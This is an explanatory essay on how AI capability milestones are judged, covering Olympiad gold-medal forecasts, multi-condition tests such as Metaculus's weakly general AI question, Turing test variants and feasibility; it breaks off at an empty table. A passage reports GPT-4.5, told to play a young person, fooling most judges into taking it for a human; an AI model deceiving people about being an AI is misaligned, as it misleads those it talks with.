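When a test has few tasks and a score is close to the threshold, chance can determine whether the milestone counts as met. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% and Opus 4.7 scored 18.2%, a difference of fewer than three tasks out of 108. Another run, or another 108 tasks of the same kind, might reverse their order.

The forecaster who asked for at least 90 acceptable translations out of 100 has the same problem. Suppose a system's translations are acceptable 88% of the time over the long run, and that each news report is an independent trial. The standard error of its score is

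√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.032,

or about three percentage points, which is more than the two points by which it falls short. The binomial distribution gives it a 33% chance of reaching 90 anyway. A better system, with a long-run rate of 92%, would fail 18% of the time.

Read literally, the milestone depends only on the score on those 100 reports, so a lucky pass counts. A judge who goes by intent has more reason to worry about lucky passes, especially since any AI system may attempt the test. If five companies each tried it with a system at 88%, and their results were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 87%. The forecaster could have also required a pass on a second set of 100 reports. That would reduce each 88% system's chance to 11%, but a system at 92% would then fail about a third of the time.

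## The Mathematical Olympiad gold medal judged under several rules

Many forecasters have predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for high school students, but they set different conditions. When OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score in July 2025, some of the forecasts were met but others were not.

### How the Olympiad awards gold

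Each country can send six students, who sit two exams on separate days. Each exam has three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours. The problems require proofs, so a correct answer without an argument earns very little. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

The organisers choose the cut-off for a gold medal after the contest. They aim to give gold to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, but contestants with equal scores must get the same medal. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that 67 of 630 contestants won gold in 2025, which is more than a tenth. The cut-off was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

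Several forecasters ruled out partial credit for an AI, so its score would always be a multiple of seven. It would need to solve four problems if the gold cut-off were 28, but five if it were 29. A student could reach 29 with four complete solutions and one point for a promising start on a fifth problem. Gold may therefore be much harder for such an AI to win in one year than in the next, even if the problems are equally difficult.

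### What each forecast required

The strictest conditions came from the IMO Grand Challenge, which a group of researchers announced in late 2019. They proposed that the AI receive each problem and write each proof in Lean, a computer language for mathematics. Software can check every step of such a proof, which removes most arguments about marking. The AI would have as much time as a student and unlimited computing power, but no internet access, and it would receive no partial credit. Its developers would have to release it as open-source software before the first day of the contest. The organisers called these rules "only a preliminary proposal", and it seems nobody settled a final version.

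Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, made forecasts based on the Challenge. Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that he gave an 8% probability that an AI built before the contest would win gold between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

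Yudkowsky then noticed the open-source rule. He called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast as a probability that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. The new forecast dropped the rule, but it also extended the deadline by about five months and was no longer tied to a particular exam. He suggested that developers could demonstrate the capability on past problems they had kept out of the training data.

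Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on these forecasts, was to resolve as Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted the conditions he would use:

- The AI could write its proofs in a formal language or in ordinary prose. If it used prose, it had to submit a single proof for each problem, though it could write many and choose its favourite.
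- There would be no partial credit. A company could mark its own AI's work if the marking looked defensible to him.
- The AI had four and a half hours for each day's problems. If a company would not say how long its system took, and the system seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, he would assume that it had gone over the limit.
- The developers had to choose their software and settings before seeing the problems. They could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the one that won gold.

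He would give a company the benefit of the doubt on the last condition if it made its attempt within a week of the contest.

Traders had already argued about whether results on past Olympiad problems should count. One thought that a new model should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another replied that such a model would not have been built before the 2024 contest, as Christiano's forecast required. Christiano joined the discussion on Manifold and said that at that point he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad. In another comment on the market, he wrote that a forecast allowing any past Olympiad at any time would have deserved a much higher probability. Allowing attempts at the 2025 problems until the end of the year would have raised his own forecast only from 8% to about 10%.

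Another market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, avoided this argument by excluding earlier exams from the start. The AI needed a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems, within the human time limits and without the internet, and reliable publications had to report the result within a month. The AI could use formal or ordinary language, and its developers did not have to release it.

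The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a tournament with 169 participants that asked in what year an AI would win gold at the Olympiad. Some participants were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. They made their forecasts between June and October 2022, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

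### The results of 2024 and 2025

DeepMind came within one point of gold in 2024, when its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems for 28 points. People had translated the problems into formal language. The systems took two to three days, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*.

That result also exposed a weakness in Christiano's definition of the hardest problem. The definition normally selected problem 6, but it selected problem 3 if problem 3 was about combinatorics (counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was about algebra, as happened in 2024. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five students solved, but not problem 3, so it would have missed the milestone even without a time limit. Christiano had written that he would prefer to choose the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but that it seemed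 better to commit to a procedure.

In 2025 OpenAI and DeepMind used language models that read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. Both solved the first five problems and scored 35 points. ByteDance and the start-up Harmonic used Lean. In the Scientific American opinion article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl wrote that people had to rewrite the questions for these systems, which then needed days to solve them.

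| Result | Problems solved | Language of the proofs | Time | Who or what checked the proofs | Public before the exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2024 | 4 | formal | two to three days | software and two outside mathematicians | no |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 5 | ordinary | two sessions of 4.5 hours | three former medallists, for OpenAI | no |
| DeepMind, 2025 | 5 | ordinary | two sessions of 4.5 hours | Olympiad markers | no |
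| ByteDance, 2025 | 4 | Lean | days | software | no |
| Harmonic, 2025 | 5 | Lean | days | software | no |

OpenAI and DeepMind each submitted one solution to each problem they solved, but their models may have made more than one attempt before submission. DeepMind's model explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them before answering. DeepMind had also given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints about Olympiad mathematics.

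### Formal and ordinary proofs

Requiring proofs in Lean could make the exam harder or easier. A Lean proof has to justify every step, including small ones that a prose proof can leave to the reader. But Lean also checks each proof immediately, so a system can keep trying until one works. A commenter on Manifold wrote that an AI using formal proofs could make a billion attempts, whereas one using prose would get a single attempt because nobody would mark ten versions of its solution. Some systems might therefore win gold only in Lean and others only in prose, so neither test is stricter.

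Translating a problem into Lean can also make it easier. In 2025, five of the six problems asked contestants to find an answer, such as the smallest possible number of tiles, and prove it correct. Most tests of AI provers include the correct answer in the Lean statement, so the system only has to prove it. Joseph Myers, who published unofficial Lean versions of the 2025 problems, left both the answer and the proof to be filled in. In his Lean forum discussion *IMO 2025 problem statements* (2025), he wrote that developers who did not use a common translation would deserve criticism for making their results hard to compare.

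In the same discussion, Jason Rute said that, as he understood it, DeepMind's Gemini model suggested candidate answers in 2024 and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. He said AlphaProof could usually disprove wrong answers quickly, which let it concentrate on the plausible ones. Christiano's conditions would have allowed this method, since they required the AI to produce the answer but not to get it right on the first try. They also required that the formal version of a problem give no meaningful help to a human contestant who saw it.

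### One set of results, several verdicts

The reasons in brackets are the conditions that each result failed.

| Specification | DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | DeepMind, 2025 | ByteDance, 2025 | Harmonic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge | not met (score, time, release) | not met (language, release) | not met (language, release) | not met (score, time, release) | not met (time, release) |
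| Christiano's 8% forecast, under his 2025 conditions | not met (score, time, year) | met | met | not met (score, time) | not met (time) |
| Christiano's 4% forecast on the hardest problem | not met | not met | not met | not met | not met |
| Yudkowsky's "technical capability" by the end of 2025 | not met (score) | met | met | not met (score) | arguable |
| Manifold market on the 2025 exam | not met (score, time, year) | met | met | not met (score, time) | not met (time) |
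| Tournament question, as the institute judged it | not met (score) | met | met | not met (score) | arguable |

The two "arguable" entries concern Harmonic's extra time. Harmonic had the "capability" if that means only that a machine could produce the proofs, but not if the Challenge's time limit still applied. Nobody needed to settle this question because OpenAI and DeepMind had results that met the limit.

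The market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky forecasts resolved as Yes, and Christiano confirmed the verdict, according to a comment on his original post. The Forecasting Research Institute also counted the 2025 results. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to gold-level performance in July 2025, and domain experts 8.6%. If the institute had required open release, as the Grand Challenge did, these low probabilities would have looked well judged that summer.

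Other questions depended on whether the AI had been released to the public. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved as No on 29 July. The verdict is open to dispute because two researchers claimed that month to have won gold with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public. Their paper, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), describes software that has a model check and improve its own proofs. The market's creator had asked for credible evidence that people outside the company that developed the AI could run it and produce the solutions. The claim might have met that condition if "an AI" means the model alone, but the public could not have used the complete system, including the software around the model, before the exam. The researchers also had not announced their method in advance,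 and nobody had independently verified the result, so No was probably the safer verdict.

A similar Metaculus question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), stayed open after the 2025 results, and its forecasters later gave a combined estimate of 15 August 2026.

People traded about $1 million in a real-money market on whether "any AI" would win gold by the end of 2025. Under the market's rules, the AI had to win either the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, a competition meant to encourage the open development of mathematical AI. Unlike the Challenge, the AIMO Prize requires the AI to read the problems as students do and write proofs that people can read. A closed model that OpenAI had tested privately could win neither. Trades listed in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* priced a share that paid $1 for a Yes at a tenth of a cent.

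### What the Grand Challenge was for

According to one of the people behind the Grand Challenge, the 2025 results do not meet it even when its rules are read by intent. In Thaman's *gdm claims gold medal* (2025), a discussion on the Challenge's forum, several participants said that DeepMind's result did not qualify because DeepMind had neither used Lean nor released the model. One suggested that the committee could relax both conditions. He argued that the Challenge existed to ensure that results were verifiable and reproducible, and that the Olympiad's markers had now verified DeepMind's proofs.

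Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, disagreed. He wrote that he wanted to promote open-source methods and software for checking proofs, and that the intent of the Challenge "was absolutely to demand" both. He therefore saw Lean as more than a way to make marking easier.

But other people involved with the project understood it differently. Rute (2021), writing on the same forum, concluded that the Challenge was essentially about whether a computer could win gold at the Olympiad. On that reading, the 2025 results come close to meeting it. A judge who had to choose between these two accounts of its purpose would do better to use the published proposal, even though it was preliminary, because it existed before the results and names both Lean and open release.

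### What the Olympiad confirmed

The Olympiad officially confirmed DeepMind's score but not OpenAI's. Its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed that DeepMind had earned 35 points and praised its proofs as clear and precise. OpenAI had not entered. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the Olympiad had offered to provide the problems in Lean and OpenAI had declined. OpenAI tested its own model and had three former medallists mark each proof independently until all three agreed on the score.

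A company that runs its own exam and arranges its own marking has an obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI's marking is easier to check than its exam conditions, because OpenAI published the proofs and any competent mathematician can read them. Dolinar said the Olympiad could not validate the AI companies' methods, including how much computing they used, whether people had helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. His confirmation of DeepMind's score therefore established that the proofs were correct but did not show that the model had worked alone.

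Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won gold as a student, explained why such details matter. He described several ways to change the Olympiad while still having the students write the solutions. A team leader could give the students several days, rewrite the questions, allow textbooks and computers, let the team work together, or submit only the best of six solutions. The leader could also quietly withdraw the team if no solution was good enough. Tao thought that a student who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold with some of these changes. He declined to comment on any AI result whose developers had not disclosed their method before the contest.

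Riehl raised a similar objection to systems that write several solutions and submit the best one. She compared this to letting a group of students work separately and then choose one answer to submit, which would probably raise human scores too.

These are good reasons not to say that an AI beat the students on equal terms. They undermine the forecasts less, because the forecasters had considered and allowed some of the same advantages. Christiano let an AI write many proofs and choose one. The Grand Challenge set no limit on computing power, so any number of copies of a model could work at once. A forecast that "an AI" will win gold is true if one company succeeds, even if many others fail without announcing it. Extra time, internet access or human help during the exam would change the verdict. OpenAI said its model had none of these, and a judge has to decide whether to believe it.

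Arguably, the exact conditions also matter little for the broader question of what AI can do. Most teenagers would score zero even with a week, a textbook and help from five friends. Tao's example concerns students already good enough to represent their countries, so better conditions can plausibly move them from bronze to gold. Conditions could likewise change which AI system comes first, or whether a system scores 28 or 35, but they would not enable a system with no mathematical ability to win a medal.

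### How hard the 2025 problems were

Even if the forecasters who predicted gold were right, they may have learned little from the medal. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that the exam had an unlucky mix of problems. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. His scale runs from 5 for an easy Olympiad problem to 50 for what he calls a "brutal" one.

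| Problem | Subject | Difficulty rating | OpenAI and DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | combinatorics and geometry | 5 | solved |
| 2 | geometry | 20 | solved |
| 3 | number theory | 25 | solved |
| 4 | number theory | 15 | solved |
| 5 | algebra | 15 | solved |
| 6 | combinatorics | 50 | not solved |

An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 exam had five problems rated 25 or lower, which has happened only one other time since 2000. Google had already reported in May that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Those five problems were therefore no harder than ones AI systems had already solved. Failing problem 6 was not informative either, because that problem was much harder than anything an AI had solved. A problem rated 35 or 40 would have shown more about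 how much the new models had improved.

Christiano had partly foreseen this when he made his forecast. He worried that an AI might win gold in a year with a low cut-off and several problems of kinds that are easy for machines. He estimated that an AI able to solve such problems would score enough for gold in 10 to 20% of years. A commenter on his post, who had served on the jury of another mathematics contest, gave the example of the 2015 Olympiad, where specialised software might have scored 35 without being able to do hard combinatorics.

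Epoch AI thought the result showed that the models had become more reliable. The models submitted one proof for each of the five problems, and none contained a logical gap. A model that solves each problem 80% of the time would solve all five only 33% of the time, assuming that its successes are independent. At 95% per problem, the chance rises to 77%. Public models were much less reliable. In a separate test on the same exam, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 when it had four attempts. None of them solved problem 1, although students found it the easiest. OpenAI's and DeepMind's models did solve it, but they used paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen explained in one sentence about deleting a side of a triangle.

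### The perfect scores of 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, each announced that an AI had scored 42 out of 42 on that year's Mathematical Olympiad problems. Seven of the 666 students at the Olympiad in Shanghai also scored 42. According to Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the companies said that they had received the problems only after the students finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu added that its rules prohibited human intervention and that the Olympiad's organisers had graded its proofs. AFP's report states the timing as fact but attributes the ban on human help and the official grading only to Xiaohongshu. It quotes no organiser and doesn't mention who graded Huawei's proofs.

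If the scores are right, the cut-off and partial credit are not in dispute, and the AIs must have solved the hardest problem, however one defines it. But they did so a year too late for Christiano's 4% forecast, which covered exams only up to 2025. The Grand Challenge would still require proofs in Lean and an open-source system.

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported that he gave the 2026 problems to four other AI models and that all four scored 42. One was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Moonshot had made Kimi K3 freely available before the exam, Das's test might help settle the Metaculus question about an open-source AI. A judge would first need to know who marked the proofs, how long the model took and whether it could search the internet, where solutions usually appear within hours of the exam.

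## Milestones with several conditions

When a specification requires one system to meet every condition, it is a mistake to combine conditions met by different systems. In 2025 Harmonic solved five Olympiad problems in Lean, while OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five within the time limit. The IMO Grand Challenge required one system to do both, and none did. Someone who checked its rules separately could have counted Lean as met by Harmonic and the time limit as met by DeepMind, and wrongly concluded that only open release remained.

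### Counting conditions and counting systems

Suppose the translation forecaster also predicts that by the end of 2027 a single system will translate her radio reports, summarise them, name the speakers and run offline on a laptop. Three companies test their systems.

| System | Translates | Summarises | Names speakers | Runs on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | no | yes | yes | no |
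| C | no | no | yes | yes |

No system meets more than two of the four conditions, so none of them has met the milestone. A journalist could still report that AI now meets all four, because every column has a "yes".

These two ways of counting can give very different results. If each system had an independent 50% chance of meeting each condition, three systems would have a 59% chance of covering all four conditions between them, but only an 18% chance that at least one system met all four. Twenty systems would almost certainly cover all four between them, but the chance that at least one system met all four would still be only 72%.

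The companies could join their systems with a program that sends each request to A or B. The combination would translate, summarise and name speakers, but it would not run on a laptop. Joining systems helps meet conditions about what a system can do, but not limits on size, cost or training data, because those limits apply to all the parts.

Even a judge who looks at only one system can be too confident that it meets every condition. If the system has a 90% probability of meeting each of four conditions, and the conditions are independent, the probability that it meets all four is 66%. Without independence, that probability could be as low as 60%, if no two failures ever happen together, or as high as 90%, if all four conditions always fail together.

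### Metaculus's question on weakly general AI

A well-known forecast with this structure is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which about 1,800 people had answered by October 2026. An older version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four things that a single system must be able to do:

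- It must reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation, "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
- It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande. These tests use common sense to work out what a word refers to. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, the system has to say which of them is too big.
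- It must reach the 75th percentile of students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020. It may use only images of the exam pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- It must learn Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game about exploring a pyramid full of traps, from the screen and the standard controls. It must explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

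The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or describe its progress and identify objects while it plays. The rule's stated purpose is to exclude a cobbled-together set of specialised programs.

Requiring one unified system to meet every condition is a weaker test than it may seem. According to *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a company could fine-tune one language model on SAT problems, Winogrande and a game. The model would count as unified because the same network would handle every task and could explain its answers. But the essay also notes that fine-tuning a model on one task probably makes it worse at dissimilar ones, so meeting all the conditions together could be harder than meeting each alone.

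A language model that starts a separate game-playing program and reads out its log is a harder case. It could describe its progress and identify objects, as in the examples, but it looks like the kind of assembly the author wanted to exclude. It is less clear what a judge should do if the language model had written and trained the game-playing program itself.

A company could settle the question without publishing four scores, because Metaculus also accepts a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the conditions. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

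### The claim that only the Atari game remained

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies AI, wrote on X that three of the four conditions had been met, all but the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. These are three different models, so even if each result was good enough, the results don't show that a single system met all three conditions.

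Mollick could reasonably reply that it hardly matters which model passed each exam first, because newer models can generally do what older ones did. But this argument requires the older models to have passed, and the published scores don't show a pass on the Winograd test. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 scored 77.7% on Winogrande and at most 89.7% on the original Winograd questions, both below the 90% mark. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande in 2023. Other researchers had already passed 90% by fine-tuning models on Winogrande's own training questions, but such a model still has to meet the other three conditions. A leading model from 2026 would very likely score above 90% without special training.

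GPT-4's SAT result is better. OpenAI reported a mathematics score of 700 out of 800, which it placed at the 89th percentile. Blockchain.News describes the requirement as "75% SAT performance", which confuses the share of questions answered correctly with a rank among students, but GPT-4 scored 100 points above the actual requirement. However, OpenAI supplied the questions as text and added images only where a question needed them. The specified test requires the model to read everything from page images, so OpenAI's test was easier and its result doesn't settle whether GPT-4 met the condition. Newer models read images much better and could probably handle this extra step.

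The limit on training data is a bigger obstacle. Practice exams are widely available online, so a model trained on much of the public web has probably seen more than ten of them. Companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check. Read literally, the limit might disqualify every leading language model. Testing a model on a newly written exam in the same style would show whether it relied on memory, which is presumably what the author cared about, but passing that exam would not satisfy the limit as written. At least one later quotation of the condition omits the limit, so a judge would first have to establish which wording applies.

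### Exploring 24 rooms in 100 hours

Programs built for video games come closest to the Montezuma's Revenge condition. *TopoExplore* (2026) tested Go-Explore, a method that records the places it has reached and returns to them to explore further, in 50 runs. Go-Explore reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of the runs, and the median successful run took 42 million frames. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames, so the median successful run took about 194 hours. If the researchers counted only every fourth frame, as is common in Atari research, it took about 778 hours.

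At least half of the successful runs therefore went well over the limit, though some of the others may have stayed within it. The extra time makes the test easier than the specified one. It may also be easier because many versions of Go-Explore return to a place by reloading a saved copy of the game, which a player cannot do with the standard controls.

A high score in the game is not enough either. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes an agent that learns from the screen image and makes some of its largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge. But a player can finish the first level without visiting all 24 rooms, and training an agent to maximise its score does not specifically encourage it to visit them all. An agent could therefore reach later levels without meeting the condition, or meet it with a low score.

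None of these programs can discuss an SAT problem. Language models can, but *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o could not play Montezuma's Revenge, even though it understood the game and recognised that it had to get the key. This is weak evidence about later models, and GPT-4o did not get 100 hours of practice. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that language models have become much better at exploring, but those games are turn-based, whereas Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps.

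A language model may also have read a walkthrough of this game or seen a map of the pyramid. The condition limits hours of play and doesn't mention reading. A judge who reads it literally would have to accept a model that found all 24 rooms from memory, although the word "learn" suggests that the author didn't intend this to count.

### Different tests called the Turing test

The remaining condition is the hardest to judge, because people use the name "Turing test" for tests with different judges, lengths and pass marks. In 1950, Alan Turing forecast that in about fifty years a computer would do so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. This means the computer would fool at least 30% of interrogators.

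In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33% of judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers had turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark, which the chatbot met about fourteen years later than he had predicted. The chatbot claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges an innocent explanation for its strange answers and poor English. Turing's wording permits this trick, even if a program that needs it shows little general ability.

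Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a better-controlled experiment in 2025. Each judge texted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The judges were undergraduates and people recruited online. The researchers told GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa 3.1 to play a particular kind of young person. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* gives the results.

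| System | Judges took it for the human | Judges identified it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa 3.1, playing a persona | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

If the judges could not tell the difference, they would choose the AI half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the actual people. ELIZA, a very simple program, came within seven points of Turing's 30%. This makes Goostman's 33% look less impressive, although the two experiments had different judges and procedures.

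GPT-4.5 also needed the persona. Without it, judges took the model for the human only 36% of the time, which would still meet Turing's mark but is well below half. This weakens the argument that newer models can do whatever older ones did. Companies train their assistants to be open about being AI, so a later model could be worse at pretending to be a student even if it is better at mathematics.

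Another Metaculus question requires a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The conversations must last at least two hours, and both the judges and the human participants must be experts on AI and how it fails. The judges must do their best to unmask the AI, and the human participants must do their best to prove they are human. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

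This test has a surprisingly low pass mark for one that sounds stricter than the others. If there are five human participants and every judge ranks the AI fifth out of six, the AI passes because it beats 20% of the people in every ranking. If each judge had instead compared it with one of the five people chosen at random, the AI would have seemed more human only 20% of the time, which is less than Turing's 30%. So a system that passes the long test might still fail a test like Jones and Bergen's. GPT-4.5's pass on the short test also doesn't prove that it could deceive experts for two hours.

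### When a named contest no longer runs

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest. Nobody ever won its silver prize, which was for a program that judges could not tell from a person by text alone. In *The Easy Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail* (Biever, 2023), the computer scientist Rob Wortham, whose society had hosted the contest since 2014, said it stopped after 2019 because its sponsor, Hugh Loebner, had died and the money had run out. Wortham thought language models would now have a good chance of fooling people in the contest, and called it a coincidence that it ended just before they took off.

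A forecast that a program would win the silver prize by 2030 could now come true only if somebody revived the contest. Otherwise, a literal judge would have to resolve it as No, even though the reason was a lack of prize money. Annulling the forecast would usually be fairer, unless the forecaster had considered that the contest might end. Metaculus's condition avoids this problem because it requires only the type of test that would win the prize, which anyone can run.

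Metaculus's administrators reconstructed the rules from transcripts of earlier Loebner contests, in which judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions. They concluded that the condition requires an adversarial test with "reasonably well informed judges", not judges who know little or nothing about the subject. This is a sensible reading because it relies on what the judges did when the contest existed. It also means that Jones and Bergen's test was easier in an important way, since their judges did not need to know anything about AI. GPT-4.5's success in that test is good evidence that it can fool ordinary people for five minutes, but it doesn't settle whether the model would meet the Loebner condition.

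The administrators' interpretation does not specify the length of the conversation, the number of judges or what "reliably" means. The contest's rules give little guidance on length, because the conversations lasted five minutes in some years and 25 in others. A tester could use the most demanding version of each rule, with 25-minute conversations, well-informed judges, and a requirement that they choose the AI at least as often as the person in several separate sessions. Few people could argue that a system that passed this test would have failed a real contest, though a system that failed might still have passed one of the shorter versions.

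*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Loebner condition is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. The judges choose questions to expose the machine, and a well-informed judge would no longer rely on Winograd questions, which leading models now usually get right. Reusing the questions from the 2019 contest would therefore make the test easier than it was then. If judges instead use what they have learned since, the test stays adversarial, but it becomes harder to pass as they learn more about how models fail.

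Mollick's claim was wrong as an answer to the Metaculus question, because GPT-3 missed the Winograd mark, the SAT and Turing results came from easier tests, and no single model had met all three conditions. It was more reasonable as a guess about what a leading model could do if somebody ran the tests properly. By February 2026, a leading model could probably have reached the Winograd mark and the SAT score, ignoring the limit on training data. It was much less certain that a model could reliably fool well-informed judges, so the Atari game was not the only real obstacle.

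### How the median date moved

Mollick returned to the subject in March 2026. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he pointed out, as an oddity, that forecasters on Metaculus expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT came out. The median date, with half of the forecast probability on either side, also moved later over the following months.

| Date of the forecast | Median date for weakly general AI |
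|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median moved about 16 months later. A median date moves later when time passes and the milestone isn't met, because forecasters have to reassign the probability they had put on dates that have passed. The change alone therefore doesn't show that forecasters became more pessimistic about AI.

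A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% probability to a date before 9 January 2026, 50% to one before 19 April 2027 and 75% to one before 5 June 2030. Drawing a straight line between the first two points puts about 36% of the probability before 26 July 2026. If forecasters had ruled out dates before then and changed nothing else, the new median would be about July 2029, with half of the remaining 64% falling before it. The actual median in July 2026 was almost eleven months earlier. So forecasters may have become more optimistic about AI even though their median date moved later.

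The calculation assumes that everybody updates their forecast, which is unlikely, and that the probability is spread evenly between the known points. New forecasters also joined during the year, and existing ones may have changed their minds about how strictly judges would read the Loebner condition. The dates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, or to explain why the median moved almost a year earlier between July and October 2026.

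The question was still open on 26 October, when Metaculus showed a 25% probability that the answer was a date before 23 September 2026, more than a month earlier. Some of that probability may come from people who had not updated their forecasts. But the question resolves to the date on which somebody first publicly described the successful system and its capabilities, even if the judges accept it later, so a forecaster who thinks an existing model will eventually qualify has good reason to choose a past date.

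## Deciding when nobody has run the specified test

A current model might already be able to meet all four of Metaculus's conditions for weakly general AI without anybody having tested it. That would count as meeting the milestone only if the forecast is about what a system could do, rather than what one has done.

### Feasible and demonstrated

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, a task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that a later survey kept this definition and told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to do the task. This suits the respondents, who know more about machine learning than about whether a company will work on a particular video game. But somebody then has to judge whether a task is feasible when no large laboratory has tried it.

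One such task, in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*, is to play new levels of Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult, better than the best human players. The median respondent gave an even chance of this becoming feasible within four years. Researchers compete at the game in a yearly contest, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) notes that academic laboratories, which typically have less computing power, had won in most years. The contest's organisers suspected in 2021 that the task was not yet feasible, because deep learning performs poorly at it when a system has only video to work from. Their opinion deserves some weight because they had watched many attempts, but it doesn't establish what a much richer laboratory could have done in a year.

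Asking a large laboratory to try now would not help much. If it beat the best players in 2026, it would probably use methods that did not exist in 2020, so its success would not show that the task was feasible then. A success can show only that the task was feasible a little earlier. For example, if a laboratory starts in February 2027 and succeeds in December, the task was feasible by February, because the laboratory needed less than a year.

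Judges can also use "could" to fill gaps in a result. Another milestone in the 2016 survey was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten a human baseline on the 57 Atari games that researchers usually use. In *Atari early*, one of the survey's organisers asked whether DeepMind "did or could" meet each condition, and thought the result was probably enough. There are hundreds of Atari games, so this verdict relies on inferring from the 57 to the rest. That is reasonable when the milestone is defined by what is feasible, but it would be a mistake if the survey had asked what a laboratory would demonstrate.

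### Ajeya Cotra's ten forecasts

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, published ten forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do, and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts in August in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

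| Area | 80% task | August verdict | 20% task | August verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
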